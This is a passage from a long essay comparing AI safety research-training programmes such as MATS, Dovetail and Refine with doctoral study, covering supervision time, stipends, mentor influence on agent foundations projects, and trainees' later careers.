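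| A year on a failed idea | Possible | Possible only in a long extension | No | No |

### Study and pay

People who earned a US doctorate in mathematics or statistics in 2024 took a median of 5.3 years from the start of their doctoral programme. In computer science the median was 5.6 years. Counted from the start of graduate school, the medians were 6.1 and 7.0 years. These figures come from *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, a table by NCSES, the federal statistics centre for science.

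Doctoral students spend much of their first years on courses and reading. MATS leaves most of this to the trainee. In a January 2026 guide for applicants, MATS told people who mainly want a structured curriculum with clear assignments to reconsider applying. For the theory track, it treats the ability to direct one's own research as essential because the questions are so open-ended. In practice, applicants also need some tangible research to show, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd. MATS estimates that it accepts 4–7% of applicants. It therefore mostly admits people who can already do some of what the first years of a doctorate are meant to teach.

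MATS pays trainees well, but for a limited time. Trainees in autumn 2026 received $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists $7,680 a month for the extension. About three-quarters of trainees continue into an extension, according to MATS, and extensions account for roughly 60% of all time spent in the programme. A trainee who gets the longest extension has a little over fourteen months of paid research, just over a fifth of the length of the median mathematics doctorate.

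After summer 2023, MATS also asked former trainees for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come for nothing. MATS and the organisation that paid the stipends then cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour, which Rocket and colleagues estimate made room for about 18 more people. Some former trainees explained that they had savings or a job to return to. Living on savings is much easier for ten weeks than for five years, so these answers are weak evidence of what a longer theory programme would have to pay.

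### The supervision sum

Abram Demski meets each trainee alone for one hour a week and the group for two, so over ten weeks a trainee gets 30 hours with him, 10 of them alone.

*Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) reports results from *Nature*'s worldwide survey of doctoral students, including answers from 568 in the United States. Of these, 273 spent less than an hour a week with their supervisor, 249 spent one to three hours and 43 spent more than three. The median is therefore just over an hour a week.

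Suppose a student works 45 weeks a year for 5.3 years and sees the supervisor for an hour in each of those weeks:

5.3 × 45 × 1 ≈ 240 hours.

This is 24 times what Demski's trainees get alone with him, and eight times their total counting group meetings. A doctorate still supplies about 120 hours at half an hour a week, a rate many students would recognise, and about 715 hours at three hours a week.

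The estimate is rough because it combines the length of a mathematics doctorate with answers from students across the sciences, and assumes that supervisors give the same time every year. Students also reported their own hours, and some may have counted group meetings. But no reasonable change to the assumptions would bring the total near 10 hours.

Demski's trainees, though, get at least as much supervision each week as most doctoral students. Only 8% of the American students reported more than three hours. An editorial in Nature (2025) reported that about half of the students worldwide in the same survey got less than an hour, as did 61% of those in the United Kingdom and 60% in Germany. The MATS median of two hours a week in winter 2023–24 also compares well, and the mean was three because some mentors gave much more. Others gave less, and one trainee who worked remotely had a single meeting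 of 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end and did most of the project without the mentor's help.

An extension narrows the gap. If a mentor kept up the weekly hour for another year of 45 working weeks, the trainee would have 55 hours alone with them in all, nearly a quarter of the doctoral total. Mentors usually meet trainees less often during the extension, so the real total is probably lower.

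The trainee also has much less time to work between meetings. At forty hours a week, a ten-week programme provides 400 hours and a 5.3-year doctorate about 9,500. For a theorist, the lost time probably matters more than having fewer meetings, because a mentor can point out in an hour that a definition is wrong, but the trainee may need a month to find a better one.

More contact with a supervisor does seem to go with a better doctorate. Worldwide, 69% of students who saw their supervisor for less than an hour a week were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, compared with about 82% of the others. The extra time may not be the cause, because students who get on well with a supervisor may also see more of them. MATS offers research managers, which many doctoral students lack. A trainee in winter 2023–24 wrote that they wished they'd had one during their PhD.

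### Peers, examiners and credentials

Former trainees value their peers at least as much as they value their mentors. In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One wrote that independent research is gruelling and lonely, and that the people they met through MATS had made a great difference.

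Most of those peers do experiments, however, so a theorist can test an argument for why a problem matters on almost anyone there but may find only a few people able to check a proof about updateless agents. In a mathematics department, many people could check the proof, but few would know why the result mattered.

Doctoral examiners read a whole thesis and can refuse to pass it. At the MATS symposium in winter 2023–24, audience members scored ten-minute talks, giving a median score of 86 out of 100. MATS now has reviewers assess each trainee's two main pieces of work, usually a research plan and a poster, with names hidden on both sides. It uses these reviews and the mentor's endorsement to decide on extensions.

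Mentors are best placed to judge a trainee's mathematics. In winter 2023–24, mentors thought that 77% of the 56 trainees they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference. They had chosen and taught these trainees, which may have made them generous. Acceptance at a leading machine-learning conference would also be an odd test of an agency theorist, whose work might suit a philosophy journal better.

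MATS also advises people who mainly want an academic credential or something for their résumé to reconsider. Even so, when it surveyed 123 former trainees in the third quarter of 2025, 30 credited the programme with a stronger résumé, according to an unsigned analysis on a site about MATS's selection process. 32 credited it with better research skills, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Successful people were probably more likely to reply. A reference from Demski or Vanessa Kosoy would presumably mean a lot to the few organisations that employ agency theorists, and much less to a university hiring a lecturer in mathematics.

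Some people need the degree itself. In *Nature*'s survey, 21% of the American students had enrolled partly because the jobs they wanted required a PhD, and 45% wanted an academic career.

### A year on a failed idea

The median doctoral student can spend a year on an idea that fails and still have more than four years left. This is hard if an advisor or a grant requires steady results, and 41% of the students surveyed worldwide named pressure to publish as one of their main concerns. Even so, 85% of the American students were satisfied with their independence and flexibility.

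MATS trainees face the first decision about further funding after ten or twelve weeks. A trainee who has shown clearly why an approach fails could do well in the reviews, but one who is still unsure how to state the theorem has less to put on a poster. A twelve-month extension could leave room for a failed year, but the trainee would then need to find a new grant or a job with few results to show. One former trainee told MATS that living on short-term grants had become too stressful.

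In an online discussion in late 2024, a critic of MATS argued that trainees barely have time to think about the hardest questions before they must apply for the extension and write a grant proposal. A defender replied that contact with good mentors and critical peers was worth it, but agreed that beginners shouldn't have to compete for grants so early. The defender wanted to find money for some of them to explore for one or two years.

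### Wentworth's case for long study

That discussion was about *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay by John Wentworth, who had mentored in three MATS cohorts. He argued that most newcomers don't know enough to make progress on the hardest problems in alignment, and he put the level required at roughly that of a physics postdoc. He had tried to train people to this level and concluded that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study".

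He did not mean that everyone needs a doctorate. His own highest degree is an undergraduate one, although he reports that someone compared the list of subjects he has studied to a home-made doctoral programme. He also thinks a PhD in physics gives more general technical skill than one in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning.

He reasoned that people start on a confusing problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand and borrowing the tools that worked there. Physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, so they have more to borrow. He thought people could learn most of this mathematics on their own if they stayed motivated. He had given newcomers similar advice in 2021, but after trying to teach the material himself, he recommended recruiting people who already knew it.

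Wentworth blamed the way people entered the field. He thought most came through effective altruist student clubs and were ordinary science and engineering undergraduates from ordinary universities. He illustrated the problem with two imaginary computer science graduates who go straight into MATS, AI Safety Camp or a short grant. A reviewer of his essay objected that he got several checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS trainees.

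MATS's figures mostly support the reviewer on that point. In winter 2023–24, the highest degree completed or in progress was at most a bachelor's for 41% of trainees, a master's for 30% and a doctorate for 28%. Undergraduates made up only about a fifth of trainees over several recent cohorts.

Wentworth seems to have underestimated the trainees' education, but most of them still hadn't finished the years of study he had in mind, unless they had studied a great deal on their own. In summer 2023, 13% had a doctorate and another 10% were doing one. In the next cohort, 10% had one and about 18% were doing one. Of the 72 former trainees who answered the 2024 survey, 20% had a doctorate, and many of those doctorates were presumably in subjects that Wentworth rates below physics.

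It is harder to test whether his standard is right. Comparing the later work of theory trainees who had studied for different numbers of years would help, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The closest is MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, an unsigned analysis of three cohorts of 55 to 67 trainees each. It compares mentors' ratings with what MATS knew about trainees when they applied, including their level of education. Together, this information accounted for only 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. No single item was a strong predictor in all three.

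This is weak evidence against Wentworth. The analysis covers only people whom MATS admitted, and someone admitted without an advanced degree had probably impressed the selectors in another way. If so, education would predict little among trainees even if it mattered a lot among applicants. The ratings also cover every kind of research, and a mentor can't tell after three months whether someone will eventually solve a hard problem.

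Wentworth's evidence is limited too. He doesn't say in the essay how many people he tried to train, what they knew at the start or what they could do afterwards. A few months of his teaching may have failed for reasons another teacher could fix.

The way the programmes choose trainees suggests that their organisers partly agree with Wentworth that no short course can produce a mathematician. The theory track at MATS looks for people who have already shown that they can do hard formal work. Alex Altair turned away applicants to Dovetail whose mathematics was too weak, so its leaders' estimate that people need six weeks to learn enough agent foundations applies to those who got in. Even if Wentworth is right, a few weeks may be enough to introduce a trained mathematician to the field's problems.

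### Before, during or after a doctorate

Many trainees plan to do a doctorate as well as a programme like MATS, or already have one, so they mainly have to decide when to do the programme. One person in the 2024 survey was in their first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research begun at MATS. Another planned to stay in graduate school and apply game theory and decision theory to AI safety. They had found a subject, and perhaps some results, before committing several years to it.

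Others join partway through a doctorate. One former trainee had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. If the supervisor agrees, this looks like a good arrangement for a theorist, who gets a specialist's help with the idea and then time at the university to develop it. Another doctoral student reported that taking time away for something unrelated had slightly harmed relations with their supervisor.

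A short programme lets people who already have a doctorate change subject. About 10% of trainees are postdocs, and MATS has said it would like more. Alfred Harwood, the physicist who became co-leader of Dovetail, is close to the kind of recruit Wentworth recommends, though one case can't show how often physicists succeed. The move doesn't always last. One person in the survey was a postdoc working on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time.

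Published cases of a programme replacing a doctorate are rarer, especially in theory. One former trainee was about to pause a PhD indefinitely to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, where the work is experimental. Another was working with MIRI's agent foundations team on what they called "prosaic agent foundations", but MATS doesn't describe that person's education. Wentworth is an established theorist without a doctorate, but he had been studying for years before MATS existed.

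MATS does not present itself as a replacement for universities. Kidd has suggested that many of the people it rejects would do best to apply for a PhD in computer science or take an ordinary job in technology. That is reasonable advice for a future experimenter, but an agency theorist applying for a PhD would still have to find an advisor willing to supervise the subject.

### What trainees still lacked

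Trainees most often left without enough publications. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% said their publication record was an obstacle to a successful career in alignment, and the next winter over 60% did. The summer share was higher at the end of the programme than at the beginning, and some trainees may have become more aware of the problem as they learned what employers wanted.

Ten weeks is very little time to write a paper and get it through peer review. Of the former trainees who answered the 2024 survey, 68% had published some alignment research during or since the programme, but the most common form was a post on LessWrong, which 45% had written. A post may be enough to reach other agency theorists, but it counts for little in an academic job application. Theorists are also likely to take longer than experimenters to produce something they can submit to a journal.

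More trainees named funding as a problem at the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 programme than at the start. Finding a mentor, finding collaborators, writing grant proposals and getting experience with a particular research agenda all became smaller obstacles. By the end, trainees had a project to continue and their stipends were about to stop, although MATS later accepted most of those who applied for an extension.

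Some needs persisted long after the programme. In 2024, 46% of former trainees said they would benefit from more connections to possible collaborators, and 39% from job recommendations. A few thought MATS had kept them from developing other skills. One would otherwise have spent more time learning to program, and another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

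## Did a mentor's agenda decide which problems trainees took up?

Adam Shimi believed that trainees absorb a mentor's assumptions and then struggle to think outside them. If he was right, the projects in an agent foundations stream should closely resemble the mentor's own research. In the few streams with published work, the projects mostly did resemble it at the start of the programme, but less so when trainees had time to choose. One team spent a year with Nate Soares as its mentor, and two of its members described spending months on work that he turned out not to find promising.

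### What each stream worked on

MATS told applicants in *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* that mentors would choose the initial research directions and that trainees would normally develop their own as the programme went on. People could also apply with their own proposal instead of a mentor, though MATS warned that this route would probably be more selective. It later said that it had generally not accepted people without a mentor.

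John Wentworth gave every team in his summer 2022 stream the same argument to make precise during the research sprint. The argument was that a neural network that has learned its training data must store the relevant information in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the network compresses the data, it needs fewer weights to store it, and the others can vary without increasing its errors. Many settings of the weights then fit the data in this compressed way, so training is more likely to arrive at one of them. Wentworth wanted a version that trainees could test on a real network, extend to other kinds of system and prove.

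One team spent eight days studying very small networks trained on the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team counted the directions in which the weights could move with almost no effect on the error, and expected most training runs to end with as many of these directions as possible. Over 150 runs, the most common number was slightly below the maximum, and wider networks reached the maximum less often.

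The team then proposed a different measure of how much a network stores. Let P be the distribution of possible weights before training, and Q the distribution of weights that training produces. The measure is

KL(Q‖P) = H(Q, P) − H(Q),

where H(Q, P) is the average number of bits needed to specify a setting drawn from Q in a code designed for P, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q. Suppose P is uniform over 1,024 settings, and training is equally likely to end at any of 16 that fit the data. It takes 10 bits to specify one setting, but 4 of those only distinguish between settings that work equally well. The network therefore uses 6 bits to store what it has learned. The team thought that specialists probably knew all of this already.

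Another team chose a different part of the assignment because it expected most of the others to measure the same thing. It asked when two networks work the same way internally. It trained 20 networks to return the first of five bits and 20 to return an arbitrary but fixed bit for each input, then compared the information in their layers. The team later decided that the experiment rested on more doubtful reasoning than the theory it was meant to test. The trainees had picked the question and the method themselves, within a problem Wentworth had set.

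They had more freedom after the sprint. When some of Wentworth's trainees had to choose a project, they began by arguing in a shared document about what the hardest part of alignment is. *The Core of the Alignment Problem is* lists ten candidates and the claims that would support each. Some came from Wentworth's work, such as the "pointers problem" of how to specify anything in the world precisely enough for a powerful AI to pursue it safely. Another candidate was the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to new situations while its good behaviour does not. The trainees settled on distribution shift, the general problem of getting an AI to keep pursuing the right goal in situations unlike its training.

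*Finding Goals in the World Model*, another project from the stream, began with something like Wentworth's idea of "retargeting the search", finding the part of an AI that searches for plans and giving it a different goal. But most of the mathematics came from Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, the proposal that Tamsin Leake explained at Refine. In the trainees' design, an AI first learns a model of the world. One program finds the human operator in that model, and another infers what the operator wants, favouring goals that are simple and that the operator is good at achieving. The AI then looks for actions that serve those goals.

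The trainees wrote that they had simplified PreDCA and lost much of its rigour, but could understand and criticise their own version better. They tested it only on a very small example. By the end, one of them thought the main problem with the approach was inner misalignment, in which a learned part of a system acquires a goal of its own. They had previously thought it was a side issue. They also understood better why Kosoy had developed a more elaborate theory.

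That problem led to another idea, a training method in which an agent sometimes has unusually powerful actions. Because the available actions keep changing, the agent has to learn to judge them by their consequences.

Jeremy Gillen's work on soft optimisation also seems to have come out of the trainees' discussions. One of the people who wrote the list of ten candidates named the quantilizer paper as a favourite in the comments on it. The group had discussed making a quantilizer optimise less when it is less certain of its goal, which is close to what Gillen later proposed. Thomas Larsen wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety, according to MATS.

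The table sorts these projects, together with published or publicly described work from three other agent foundations streams.

| Stream | Project | Whose problem was it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, summer 2022 sprint | Why training favours compressed solutions | Mentor's |
| Wentworth, summer 2022 sprint | When two networks do the same thing internally | Mentor's |
| Wentworth, summer 2022 | What the core of the alignment problem is | Trainees' |
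| Wentworth, summer 2022 | Finding a person's goals in an AI's world model | Variant of mentor's |
| Wentworth, summer 2022 | Training with unusually powerful actions | Trainees' |
| Wentworth, summer 2022 | Soft optimisation | Trainees' |
| Wentworth, summer 2022 | Overview of approaches to AI safety | Trainees' |
| Soares and Hebbar, winter 2022–23 | How minds choose actions by their consequences | Mentors' |
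| Kosoy, winter 2023–24 | Building automata out of simpler parts | Mentor's |
| Ngo, summer 2025 | A theory of agency at every scale | Mentor's |

Five of the ten projects addressed a mentor's own problem, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often that happens. All four projects on a trainee's own problem came from one stream in one summer. Some of the sorting is debatable, since the project on finding a person's goals draws more on Kosoy than on Wentworth. The list also leaves out projects that trainees abandoned or never published. Abram Demski's autumn 2026 trainees, who could choose any topic within his subject, trust, finished only on 4 December.

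### From Wentworth to Dovetail

The agent-structure problem is older than any of these projects. Wentworth posed it in 2021, asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Two years later, Alex Altair included a similar question, approached through optimisation, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He describes optimisation as steering a system into a smaller set of its possible states. A ball rolling downhill does this in a simple way, and evolution and people do it too. Altair suspected that a process could optimise successfully in many different worlds only by working out which world it was in and acting accordingly, which would make it something like an agent. He wanted to know how to prove this.

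At AI Safety Camp in 2024, Altair's team took up the problem in Wentworth's terms and worked out what form a theorem would need to take. Altair started Dovetail that autumn. Its members proved a new version of the good regulator theorem. One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, took up its leaders' suggestion to extend the theorem about agents and world models. Another, Winter Cross, gave a talk on the internal structure of robust policies.

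A question that Wentworth asked in 2021 still influenced what newcomers worked on in 2026, though it had changed. Wentworth had asked what is inside an agent, whereas Cifuentes's theorem is about an agent's behaviour.

Altair seems to have kept the parts of other people's agendas that suited him. He had no advisor when he wrote his own agenda, so nobody assigned him the question, although he may well have got it from Wentworth's essay. He had been a MIRI fellow, but he left out decision theory and game theory, two of MIRI's main subjects. He explained that MIRI had already studied them fairly thoroughly and that they had never interested him much.

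At Dovetail, Altair's interests began to shape other people's work through his choice of fellows. He let his first fellows choose their own projects, but he had already turned away some applicants whose interests were too far from his.

Some people took up Wentworth's programme after only reading about it. One reader, a self-described aspiring selection theorist, compared selection theorems to a well-known result about sorting. Any program that sorts *n* items by comparing two at a time must distinguish *n*! possible orders. Each comparison has only two outcomes, so in the worst case the program needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons, which means 22 for ten items. The reader hoped for equally general theorems about the safety of AI systems.

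But this reader also thought Wentworth was mistaken to focus on agents, because the first very powerful AI might be more like a language model, which may not be an agent in the usual sense. The reader proposed studying whatever an optimisation process produces, whether or not it is an agent. So a newcomer can pick up an agenda and start disagreeing with it even without a mentor.

### A year with Nate Soares

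The most detailed account of a mentor's influence is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), an online dialogue in which most of the team took part. Vivek Hebbar, a former MATS trainee, had asked Soares to mentor him and some friends. Soares recalled being happy to give them money but reluctant to spend much of his time, so they settled for occasional attention. Hebbar, Thomas Kwa and Peter Barnett started at MIRI in September 2022. James Lucassen and Larsen joined them from MATS around January, and Gillen came in May.

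Soares met the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six. If those were five-day weeks, that averages a little over three hours a week, slightly more than Demski offers his trainees, but the team had to wait five weeks for the next conversation. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week. According to Kwa, Soares said this would be a greater burden on him.

The team started with the sharp left turn. Barnett remembered that it first asked how various alignment proposals would fail, and whether anything could be done about it. The members then tried to understand how Soares saw the problem. He thought that nobody could see these failures clearly, let alone build a safe AI, without understanding how a mind reasons about consequences, so the team moved towards that subject. The team usually abandoned an approach after a few days or months, because it seemed too hard or wasn't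 what the members really wanted to know.

Later, Barnett got the impression that Soares thought the project had been about understanding cognition from the beginning. Barnett didn't remember it that way. He thought the team would have chosen different and better problems if someone had said so at the start. He guessed that Soares either wanted to see whether they could find good directions by themselves or believed that telling people what to do doesn't work. Barnett didn't feel that the team understood what Soares wanted until around June 2023, and by then he thought it was too late.

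Kwa had a similar experience. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, he asked what research Soares would approve of outside the main direction. They came up with two ideas. One was to build a system with understandable inner workings that could solve Winograd schemas, sentences containing a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. The other was to find out how neural networks change the style of a text or image. Kwa worked on them on and off for several months but made little progress. When he asked Soares for advice, he learned that Soares had never been very excited about either.

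Soares remembered telling Kwa that he didn't see how such a project would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he had something to learn from it. Soares wrote that he was trying to teach, among other things, how to follow one's own curiosity and learn from the results. He added that he had only skimmed the discussion and that his own hopes had not driven the project.

These accounts are compatible. Soares wanted the team to follow their own curiosity, but its members had come to learn how he thought. Kwa wrote that understanding Soares's views and betting on them was the whole point, and that the team would not have expected to do better without him. Under those conditions, a mentor's casual suggestion can take up months of a trainee's time, even if the mentor doesn't intend it to.

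Kwa also thought the team had learned not to argue with Soares, who became visibly distressed when he believed someone was mistaken. Kwa disagreed with him about many things but was too afraid to raise all of them. Barnett agreed that these conversations were uncomfortable.

Secrecy made the problem worse. Soares kept most of his specific ideas from the team because he feared they could also help people build more capable AI. Kwa recalled that the team needed Soares's approval to repeat the ideas he did share, though Soares said he had left such decisions to Hebbar's judgement. Because so much of the team's thinking had started with Soares, they needed long conversations to work out what they could share, and they shared little. They eventually talked to an outside researcher, who pointed out enough problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

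Soares also tried to teach a method in which the researcher starts with an intuition that something is possible and a conflicting intuition that it isn't, then works through examples and tries to prove theorems until the conflict disappears. In one exercise, someone drives past a cliff without swerving. They feel that they could have swerved, but if the universe is deterministic, they could not have. Kwa thought this was just a confusion about the word "could". Kwa got better at analysing conflicts, but he never learned how Soares found ones worth analysing.

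Kwa found the research frustrating and was disappointed with the team's output. He had gone part-time around March 2023. He blamed the team's inexperience, its difficulty communicating with Soares, and what he called Soares's somewhat eccentric methods. Still, he had learned to think more concretely about cognition, which was the main skill Soares wanted to teach.

Gillen disagreed with much of this. He wrote that he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life, though he accepted that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He found Kwa's complaint about concrete problems odd, because turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was a large part of what they were there to learn. Kwa replied that people learn a skill best on tasks they can manage at least half the time, and that theirs had been too hard for that. Hebbar was comfortable with less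 precise problems than Kwa was. He was still working on a direction he had found in June, which he said he would not have found without Soares.

### Choosing a mentor and being changed by one

Trainees usually choose mentors whose problems they already like, and mentors choose trainees who are good at those problems. A trainee's project may therefore match the mentor's agenda even if the mentor changed nothing. The application process strengthens this effect, because anyone who gets in has already spent time thinking in the mentors' terms. Since *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, applicants have had to answer questions written by each mentor. One problem for Soares and Hebbar's stream was to solve alignment under some simplifying assumptions.

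MATS deliberately lets mentors' agendas decide which problems trainees take up. In a discussion about deference, it said it selects trainees partly for their ability to take in a mentor's ideas. Several trainees have switched mentors during the programme because their interests diverged. This shows that the original mentor didn't control what they worked on, but switching also makes trainees' projects look more like their final mentors' work.

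People who changed topic when they joined or left are better evidence. Larsen worked with Wentworth and then joined Soares's team. He thought he would otherwise have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, but that is only a guess, and his interests might have changed anyway.

Gillen went from soft optimisation to Soares's questions about cognition. In the dialogue that Bird Concept and colleagues published, he said one of the problems he then worked on was how to build a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. His first version stored the agent's beliefs in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and how they depend on one another, so that the agent could replace one part with something more detailed and leave the rest alone.

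Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence, because it would have to predict how it would plan after seeing that evidence. They patched the model, worked through small examples, found new faults and patched it again. They unintentionally arrived at the reasons for some of MIRI's older research, including logical induction and work on how an agent can trust a future self whose decisions it can't yet predict.

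Gillen's account suggests that the problem may lead any careful person to the same place as the trainees, even without steering from Soares. If so, some of the resemblance between trainees' work and their mentors' comes from the subject itself.

The team members also had different plans afterwards. Kwa wanted to work on the inner workings of neural networks and on AI control, which is about using AI systems safely even if they may be trying to cause harm. Barnett was trying to work out what he believed, and wondered whether the technical problem was so hard that he should do communications or politics instead. Gillen wanted to keep working on conceptual problems such as formalising abstractions, which is central to the agenda of Wentworth, his mentor the year before.

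After working with Soares, one person was eager to continue with conceptual work and another was eager to stop. He clearly affected what they worked on during their time with him, but their own preferences seem to have mattered more once they left. The evidence is three people's plans at the end of a disappointing project, so it can't show how often this happens.

Refine is only a weak comparison. Shimi removed the specialist mentor and still got no radically different agenda, but his five participants had read the work of established researchers, and Leake got help from Kosoy. This result doesn't show that specialist mentors are harmless, and reading may pass on much of what Shimi blamed on mentors.

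MATS could test this question better than anyone outside it. Its applicants describe their interests before they meet a mentor, and some narrowly miss a place. If those who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out started with similar interests, comparing what they worked on two years later would give a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

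### How much should a beginner defer?

By 2023, critics worried that programmes like MATS were producing researchers who copied their mentors' opinions without examining them. MATS replied that it tells trainees to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor sees the problem but need not agree. Trainees in a stream generally shared an office, but MATS tried to split them up for housing and discussion groups on its general alignment course. Trainees spent far more time with one another than with mentors, which MATS thought exposed them to conflicting views. It also invited seminar speakers who disagreed with each other. Trainees had to defend their choice of project in the research plan.

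Some of these measures were weaker than they sound. Some trainees skipped the discussion groups altogether, and MATS soon dropped the course. Few of a theorist's peers could tell whether the mentor had chosen a bad definition. Soares's team at MIRI was even less likely to hear outside criticism, because it kept most of its work private.

One commenter thought MATS's worry about deference was misplaced. If the field is making any progress, the commenter argued, experienced people know things that beginners don't, so beginners should start by learning from them and largely accepting what they say. People who learn mostly from other beginners are likely to develop naive views. The commenter wanted more mentors who were willing to teach, and feared that too much suspicion of deference would discourage them.

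MATS largely agreed about the value of mentors. It warned that if nobody learns from experts, newcomers repeat basic mistakes with great confidence. To prevent this, it chose trainees who could learn a mentor's views. It also warned that a field gets stuck with its existing approaches if everybody defers to experts and nobody looks for the flaws, so it made trainees defend their assumptions to their peers.

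Barnett's year at MIRI suggests that learning a mentor's view and then questioning it can take a long time. He spent months learning to see alignment as Soares did, and by the end he could predict how Soares would criticise a proposal. He stepped back to decide whether he agreed only after that. In ten weeks, a trainee may learn a mentor's view just well enough to use it, with little time left to question it.

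Roman Leventov, who had worked for ten years as a software engineer, made a different criticism of MATS in an open letter before the summer 2023 cohort. He argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science because the field has no paradigm and overlaps with ethics, and also because they usually can't afford to run the experiments that help researchers at AI companies correct some of their mistakes. He complained that much of the alignment research he saw online was built on intuitions instead of established scientific theories.

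He wrote that universities expect students to pick up good scientific judgement mainly by being around their advisors. He thought this was already unreliable, because it depends so much on the advisor's own judgement, and would work even less well at MATS, where trainees have months with a mentor rather than years. He had looked through the previous cohort's seminars and found almost nothing on how to choose a research strategy or judge a theory, apart from a debate about interpretability and a session on technical writing.

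Leventov wanted MATS to teach these subjects in additional seminars. MATS answered that it had already run several workshops on research strategy, offered trainees individual help with it, and was planning more workshops, including some on originality. It added that mentors had the final say over which projects they offered and how they supervised them, and that much of the general teaching was optional. A trainee could therefore skip most of what MATS provided to balance a mentor's influence.

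Another reader thought the letter was wrong in several ways. For example, Leventov had played down practical experience with machine learning, and the reader replied that engineering teaches people to think concretely and helps them quickly find out when they are wrong. The reader also suspected that MATS's organisers didn't share many of Leventov's assumptions.

Leventov and Shimi both wanted trainees to learn the philosophy of science, but for different reasons. Shimi hoped it would help people invent new approaches. Leventov thought that five to seven conceptual approaches, or even fewer, would be enough, and that most people should work on developing the existing ones. He expected AI systems to eventually produce much of the research, so people would mainly need to be able to find its weaknesses. On that view, whether trainees adopt a mentor's agenda matters less than whether they can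 tell when it is failing.

### Advisors and their doctoral students

Doctoral students also choose advisors whose work they like, so studies of universities have the same difficulty separating a mentor's influence from a student's existing interests. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi partly addressed this problem by comparing mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who had similar records at the time but did not win one. They used data on nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics.

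Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as comparable students to win a prize themselves, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become a star in their field. They were also more likely to pioneer a topic. The most successful students worked on original topics rather than their mentors' topics, and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors.

The study supports part of each side's view of deference. A good mentor seems to help a lot, and students do best if they eventually move to a topic other than their mentor's. The study can't prove that leaving the mentor's topic causes success, since the most talented students may be both more independent and more likely to succeed. It also follows whole careers, so it doesn't show what students should work on in their first few months.

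A trainee who spends those months on the mentor's problem, as Ali Cataltepe did with Kosoy, starts the way many doctoral students do, but a doctoral student usually has several more years of funding to find a different problem.

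## What happened to the people who took part?

Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood learned agency theory partly through these programmes, and in 2026 they were still working on it at Dovetail, which they run together. Other trainees have moved on to forecasting, policy, testing AI systems or research at AI companies. Everyone in the table below did some work in AI safety after their training, but only some stayed in theory.

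The table covers ten people from MATS, AI Safety Camp and Nate Soares's team at MIRI, followed by the five from Refine. A dash marks missing information and doesn't mean that someone has left the field.

| Person | Programme and mentor | Next step | Position in 2026 | Still in agency theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Larsen | MATS, with Wentworth and then Soares | MIRI, then the Center for AI Policy | AI Futures Project | No |
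| Thomas Kwa | Soares's team at MIRI, then MATS for interpretability | METR | METR | No |
| Vivek Hebbar | MATS, then Soares's team | — | — | Yes in 2023 |
| Peter Barnett | Soares's team | — | — | Undecided in 2023 |
| James Lucassen | MATS, then Soares's team | — | — | — |
| Jeremy Gillen | MATS with Wentworth, then Soares's team; led a 2023 camp project | — | — | Planned to stay in 2023 |
| Alex Altair | MATS; led a 2024 camp project | Started Dovetail | Dovetail | Yes |
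| Alfred Harwood | 2024 camp, with Altair | Dovetail fellow | Dovetail | Yes |
| Benjamin Kolb | 2023 camp, with Gillen | Led a 2025 camp project | — | Partly in 2025 |
| Johannes Treutlein | MATS, with Hubinger | Doctoral study at CHAI | Anthropic | No |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Refine, with Shimi | Helped organise a theory conference | — | Close to it |
| Chin Ze Shen | Refine, with Shimi | AI Standards Lab | AI Standards Lab and Oxford | No |
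| Tamsin Leake | Refine, with Shimi | Founded Orthogonal | — | Yes after Refine |
| Linda Linsefors | Refine, with Shimi | Ran AI Safety Camp | Mentored at AFFINE | Partly |
| Paul Bricman | Refine, with Shimi | Straumli AI | — | No in 2023 |

### After MATS and AI Safety Camp

After MATS, Larsen continued his research at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. In summer 2026 MATS listed him as a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, and as a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. That fund paid for Refine and for Altair's first Dovetail fellows, so Larsen may now be judging grant applications for the kind of research he used to do.

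Unusually, Kwa spent a year on Soares's team before joining MATS, where he studied the inner workings of neural networks. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, lists him as a member of its technical staff in *Thomas Kwa*. MATS can fairly count him as a former trainee who works in AI safety, but that count wouldn't show that he had tried theory and given it up before he joined.

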